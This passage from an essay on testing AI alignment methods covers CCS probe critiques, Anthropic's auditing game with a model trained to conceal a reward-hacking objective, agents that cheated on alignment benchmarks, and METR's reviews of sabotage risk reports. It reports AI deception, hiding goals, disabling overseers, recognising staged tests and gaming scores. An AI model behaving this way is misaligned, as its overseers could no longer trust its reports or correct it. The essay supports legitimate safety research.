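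Some of the low scores were also unavoidable. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of their estimate rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A confident sceptic will always expect to learn little, whether or not the confidence is justified.

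The rankings were also fragile because each group had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues tested them by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. A few of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

Nearly all the questions run until 2030. A question can resolve "yes" at any time but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline, so an early score would mostly count events that had happened. That would favor the concerned group, which gave higher probabilities on most of the questions.

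An earlier comparison comes from the 2022 tournament, in which the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups underestimated the pace of progress. Accuracy about a mathematics competition is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust whichever group does better by 2030 on its forecasts for the rest of the century.

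### From the size of a risk to the merit of a method

The study measured how dangerous people think AI is. Participants didn't judge any alignment method, and their answers don't show which method to use. For example, one person might trust debate but expect governments to fail, while another thinks debate is useless but expects governments to cope, and both could put the risk at 20%.

Two of the questions came close to asking about methods. One was whether there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. It would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but wouldn't change the median sceptic's. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether it had happened, so Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the answers may mostly reflect how much participants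 trusted those experts. The groups could agree on its probability without agreeing on who should make that decision.

The other question was whether someone would build a language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and still performs well on many other tasks. The developers would have to demonstrate this with both resistance to deliberate attacks and robust theoretical reasoning. If they succeeded, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 8%. Several attributed this to the theoretical reasoning, because it would mean that researchers understood these models far better than they do now. Resistance to attacks alone would have impressed them much less. A laboratory with good test results but no theory could therefore consider the problem solved without changing its critics' minds.

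### Christiano and Conjecture

Christiano argued more directly about methods on 11 December 2022, when he discussed the difficulty of alignment on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour ("GA" in the transcript) was the more pessimistic of the two. Conjecture published the exchange in a series of discussions with people from other organisations.

Christiano and Alfour began with how much AI companies would invest in alignment. Christiano predicted 5–50% of total investment and Alfour 1–5%. Christiano doubted that they could check these forecasts later, because he expected Alfour to look at the spending and say that it wasn't real alignment work. Alfour agreed that this was what he had meant. To test the forecasts, they would first have had to agree on which alignment methods were any good.

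Alfour thought alignment was hard mainly because researchers get little feedback. In Alfour's view, they are bad at breaking down and agreeing on abstract ideas such as "intelligence". Christiano replied that most plausible methods have their own tests. If a method depends on understanding how a model works internally, researchers can check whether they understand this in a model that isn't yet dangerous. If it depends on a model being unable to tell a staged test from real use, they can check whether the model can tell the difference.

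Alfour doubted that success in the laboratory would last. A deployed model might, for example, take notes on the internet and use them for part of its planning. A tool that inspects the model's internal numbers would miss the notes. Christiano asked why models would learn to escape such tools at about the time they became catastrophic. Alfour answered that the escape would cause the catastrophe.

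Christiano and Alfour discussed one method in detail. Christiano described training a planning AI by sampling its decisions and having people judge them with help from a supervising AI. Alfour worried that the planner would eventually propose plans more complex and dangerous than anything in its training, and that the supervisor couldn't evaluate them. Christiano asked why the planner would cope with these new situations when the supervisor couldn't, since both would learn from the same data. Alfour suggested several ways the planner could become more capable, but Christiano didn't think they explained why the supervisor would fall behind. During the exchange, they also found that Alfour had misunderstood parts of the proposal, and Christiano cleared these up.

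By the end, Christiano and Alfour both accepted in principle that a model with somewhere to write things down, even pencil and paper, can think in ways the model alone can't. Such a system could deliberately take power from everyone without the model containing any representation of that aim. Christiano also broadly agreed that several standard methods, including training on human feedback and studying a model's internals, wouldn't help with the wider risks Alfour had in mind.

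Christiano and Alfour disagreed about what would count as evidence. Christiano proposed an experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it tries to cheat. The AI behaves well until it is clever enough to disable the overseer, and then does so without any earlier failed attempts. He thought this would persuade the leading companies that the danger was real. Alfour expected people to dismiss bad behaviour in the lab, and he didn't expect an AI in the real world to misbehave until it was powerful enough to win.

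Christiano acknowledged weaknesses in his own test, including that companies might believe the result but delay only briefly, and that a deceptive AI might appear without any comparable warning in the laboratory. The test was also one-sided. It could show that a danger exists, but neither man named a result that would have made Alfour trust a method for preventing it.

### Why a method is harder to put to the test

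Opponents can also publish what they agree on without running a test. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, wrote a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts a much slower transformation. They agreed, among other things, that alignment is an unsolved problem. Such a statement helps a government see which policies both camps would support. But it doesn't show which method would solve the problem, and none of the signatories had to risk being wrong.

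Kahneman's procedure needs a claim that stays fixed long enough to test, but alignment methods change. If debate fails an experiment, its supporters can reasonably blame undertrained judges or crude rules, and then improve them. If it succeeds, a critic can reasonably say that the models were too weak to find a lie that would win. The forecasters' dispute had an end date of 2100, but there is no date by which supporters could show that debate will keep AI honest, because the next model might defeat it.

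Even a well-run experiment won't narrow a disagreement on average if only one side thinks it is relevant. Suppose a supporter gives a method a 60% chance of working on AI far beyond today's, and a critic gives it 5%. They agree on an experiment with a current model, and both give it a 50% chance of success. The supporter would move to 70% after a success and 50% after a failure. The critic, who thinks results on current models aren't evidence about later ones, would stay at 5% either way. The gap between them, now 55 points, would be 65 after a success and 45 after a failure, which still averages 55.

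Soares comes close to being a critic whom no experiment could prove wrong, since he said that good behaviour from today's models wouldn't count against his view. The same problem arises with someone who holds the worst-case standard, because no number of successful experiments could oblige them to accept the method. In a collaboration with either critic, the results could count only against the method's supporters.

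A supporter and a critic could still collaborate on testing a smaller claim. For ELK, they could choose a model, train a reporter on questions people can answer, and have an arbiter hold back harder questions with known answers. They would agree in advance on the date, the number of honest answers required to pass, and what each would say publicly after a pass or a failure. If the reporter failed, the supporter would have to stop claiming that honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones in that model. If it passed, the critic would have to stop denying this, but could still doubt that the method would work on a superintelligence.

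## Experimental tests run by people who did not design the method

If a method is public and works on models a critic can use, the critic can run it without negotiating with a supporter. Readers can then see what it did. Somebody still has to choose the test, and a critic who needs private models or training data has to ask the laboratory that owns them.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding knowledge stored in a language model, which may differ from the model's output. Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It aimed to elicit latent knowledge (ELK) without using any answers from people, so its training data contained no human mistakes for it to copy.

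The researcher writes each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both versions, and the researcher records some of the numbers inside the network each time, then rescales them to remove the obvious difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". A small program called a probe converts the rescaled numbers into a probability that the text is true. Burns and colleagues train only the probe and leave the language model unchanged.

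Call the probe's probability *p⁺* for the "Yes" version and *p⁻* for the "No" version. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible across all the questions:

*loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²*

The first part of the loss rewards consistency, meaning that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving both versions 50% every time, so the second part rewards confidence. It adds a penalty of 0.25 when both are at 50% and none when one is at 100% and the other at 0%. Burns and colleagues argued that few things in a network apart from knowledge would have this structure, so a probe with a low loss should have found that knowledge.

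Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), five researchers at Google DeepMind and one at Google Research, tested this argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They first proved that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can have a perfect loss. Suppose someone adds the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each question at random. One probe follows the truth, and another answers "Yes" whenever it finds "Banana":

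| Question | Added word | Truth probe (*p⁺*, *p⁻*) | Banana probe (*p⁺*, *p⁻*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Do fish have fur? | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is ice hot? | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss in every row, even though the banana probe's answers are that fish have fur and Paris isn't in France. Real probes rarely output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a more general version. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability *p* with 1 − *p* reverses the answers but leaves the loss unchanged, after a small correction to the formula that removes an unjustified bias toward low probabilities.

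Proving that a bad probe exists doesn't show that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran the banana test on film reviews, asking whether each review was positive or negative. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. The method did well without the extra words, but adding them reduced its accuracy on the reviews to 50%, no better than guessing. A substantial number of the probes identified the extra word every time.

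Real data is unlikely to contain a stray "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The text introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each one, positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This looks very much like the ELK report's human simulator, which answers with whatever a person would believe. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have been detecting whether the word given as Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

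In a third experiment, Alice never gave her opinion of the text in question. The researchers explained that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods mostly kept giving the right answer, so the result was less clear than when she stated her opinions.

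The researchers also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data varies most and does not use consistency. The two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Scott Emmons had already calculated from Burns's results that principal component analysis was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. The consistency requirement in CCS, which was supposed to single out knowledge, may therefore have contributed very little.

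*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts this criticism and explains it. Rescaling removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, which is the answer at the end. CCS then implicitly relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. This assumption fails when the prompt includes the opinion of a character named Alice.

Burns suggested in 2022 that a network would contain only a few features that resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that features representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting internet text. Their experiments don't settle the disagreement, because each added only one rival feature. They also expect future methods that use extra consistency rules to have the same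 problem, but they call this speculation.

Still, this test resolved more than most arguments about ELK. A reader who distrusts Google DeepMind can check the proof, which is a few lines long, and repeat the experiment by adding "Banana" to some film reviews. The researchers reused three of Burns's datasets and one of his models, and he commented on a draft, so they probably didn't misunderstand his method. Their criterion was also hard to dispute, since a probe for knowledge shouldn't detect a random word instead.

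### Anthropic's auditing game

Farquhar's team could check the probes because it knew whether each review was positive. Nobody has similar labels for the goals of a real model. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is, so their findings can be checked against a known answer.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted flaw was a tendency to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. To plant this flaw, Anthropic's researchers wrote documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for Python code that names its variables in a non-standard style, and trained the model on them.

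The researchers then trained the model to act on some of these biases, and finally to conceal its objective when asked about it directly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that this had been "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the behaviour with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret.

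This is weak evidence that auditors need the weights, because only one team worked without them, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The other three teams also had an unusual advantage, because the training data included documents written to describe the biases that the model had learned to exploit. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data might contain nothing so helpful.

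The auditors were not told what the flaw was, but the game was not independent of Anthropic. The company's researchers chose and planted the flaw, so they could test auditors only on one they were able to think of and create. They also decided what each team could see. An outside organisation could plant a flaw of its own choosing, but it would need months of work and the same access to a capable model.

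The testing organisation METR made a similar criticism when Anthropic later cited auditing trials as evidence that its safety checks work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it unsurprising that auditors could catch behaviours so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially if they had the training data. It thought the trials gave little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch something much rarer or more sophisticated.

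In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the flawed model, with its datasets, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Outsiders can now test their own auditing tools on it. They can't repeat the original game with human auditors who have read about it, but an automated tool can start each run without that knowledge.

### AI systems against 28 researchers

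Another way to judge a proposal independently of its author is to give several authors the same problem and test everything they propose. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI systems wrote some of the proposals. The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is a broader claim.

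The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and revealing private information. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could see each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

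Between three and five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

*gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)*

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by ignoring a difficult benchmark. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

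The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and supplied 30, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked, published a chart for deception that compares the AI's best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average of six human ideas, which closed 20%. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, so the best human idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

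Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans couldn't iterate. An agent that scored badly could read its results and try something else, while a human researcher submitted a written plan and couldn't change it. The researcher who proposed the best human idea on deception described the training settings as "starting values to tune", and expected them to matter less than when training stopped. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks. A second attempt with gentler training might have made some of those ideas work.

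The AI's result is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 attempts. Suppose every method really closes 50% of the gap, and measurement error typically moves a score by five points. The best of six methods will then appear to close about 56%, and the best of 150 about 63%.

The result is still meaningful despite these objections. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, and an agent's use of the model cost about $4 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing needed to train the small models. The agents' extra attempts don't matter to a laboratory that wants the best score for its money, but they do matter when judging whether the agents had better ideas. On deception, the ideas were much alike, as the best human method and the best AI method both trained the model to give its own honest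 answer under pressure.

A good score might still come from learning the benchmark and not the intended behaviour. Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents, and the leading method improved the model on it for all ten failures. They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI model stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On Petri's deception measure, where lower is safer, the model scored 7.5 untrained, 5.4 with a method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard, and 5.7 with the winning method. The winner apparently had no advantage over the mid-ranked method, so beating the best human idea on the benchmarks may not produce a more honest model. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of two failures and left the question open.

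The problem was much worse when agents had just one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model is processing). The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on a second, but widened the gap by 12% on a third. The agents in the main study did better partly because the organisers had chosen several good tests in advance.

A monitor, itself running on Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed that agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

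The organisers controlled this study, much as the auditing game's organisers controlled theirs. They built the AI system, picked the benchmarks and implemented their human rivals' ideas. They have published their code and benchmarks, though, so a sceptic could rerun the contest after giving some of the 28 researchers a few days to revise their methods. A rerun would still cover only failures that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

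### Two companies test each other

Most tests of a company's models happen inside the company. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic said much of the work on such tests is published after long delays or not at all, which creates blind spots.

For the exercise, each company temporarily gave the other access to its models with relaxed safety filters, so that testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved. The companies published their findings simultaneously on 27 August.

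According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious, but they often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

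A rival company has the expertise to run these tests and a commercial reason to look for faults. It also has a reason to be polite, since the other company is about to publish a report on its models. Each company chose its own tests and wrote up its own findings, so neither controlled the whole result. But they tested only models that were already on sale, so the findings came too late to influence the decision to release them. By the time OpenAI published its half, it had launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially less sycophantic.

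The arrangement also depended on the companies' goodwill. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also let outsiders examine its reasoning. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own in ways that lead to a catastrophe. They concluded it was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report, and METR reviewed a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026.

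METR wasn't testing a single alignment method, but the reports depend on whether Anthropic's methods work. The second one claims that any model trained under the company's standard practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. The two reviews differed in what METR saw and how much control Anthropic had:

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
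| Private evidence | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, calls with staff | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Anthropic's control over the review | Checked it for confidential information | Could remove sensitive information or veto publication |
| Changes Anthropic required | None | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Effect of revisions to Anthropic's report | Significant issues fell from six to three, minor ones from 17 to nine | METR dropped two significant and six minor issues |
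| METR's view of the risk | Very low | Very low but not negligible |

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and revised parts of the report after finding that the amount might not have been negligible, which readers could not have discovered from the original draft.

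METR's access was still limited. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into Opus 4. It got permission to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with what Anthropic had said.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed much of the reasoning. Its main worry was that a model may recognise a staged test and behave well because it is being tested. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised them or how this affected its behaviour. METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

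While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It cautioned that it had run and checked the two models differently. The cheating made METR suspect that Anthropic's assessment had missed other problems, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had a dangerous goal.

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior researcher was a staff survey in which none of 16 employees believed it could be made to do so within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally answered otherwise. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after somebody followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

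Anthropic privately told METR that there had been problems with an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the report's other experiments.

In other cases, METR withdrew a criticism because of something Anthropic had told it privately. For example, METR had thought Anthropic needed to explain why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did, but it dropped the point after Anthropic gave it some information about the cause. Readers know that METR withdrew the criticism but can't judge the explanation for themselves.

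METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer deciding before the release wouldn't have had this reassurance.

The reviewers also had earlier ties to the people they reviewed. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Holden Karnofsky, one of the four people who wrote the first report, had sat on ARC's board. METR's long list of published disagreements is better evidence of its independence than a lack of shared history would be. Anthropic's veto over the second review is a more serious concern. Anthropic didn't use it, but an outsider who reads a favourable review can't tell whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one. METR described the process as a pilot and said it wanted Anthropic's control in future to be limited to removing sensitive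 information.

METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report in two versions, one for the report it first received and one for the revision, so readers can see how its views changed. When it posted them, METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised text. It used the same format in May 2026 to review Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR recommended reading the original version, which shows what it found before Anthropic responded. It also promised a further review if changes to the public report materially affected its opinions.

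### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was an adviser on the 2016 review of MIRI, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator inside a company could in principle avoid some of the difficulties METR had. METR spent weeks asking questions about a document Anthropic had written, and learned about the pressure on the model's written reasoning only because it asked specifically about it. Someone present during training might have noticed the pressure without knowing to ask. An inside evaluator could also object before a model's release, when the company could still act on the objection.

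Evaluators who work inside a company may start to share the assumptions of the colleagues they see every day, and may hesitate to embarrass the company if they need its permission to stay. The value of the commitments will depend on terms like those that mattered in METR's reviews, such as whether evaluators can choose what to examine, interview staff privately, and publish conclusions the company dislikes.
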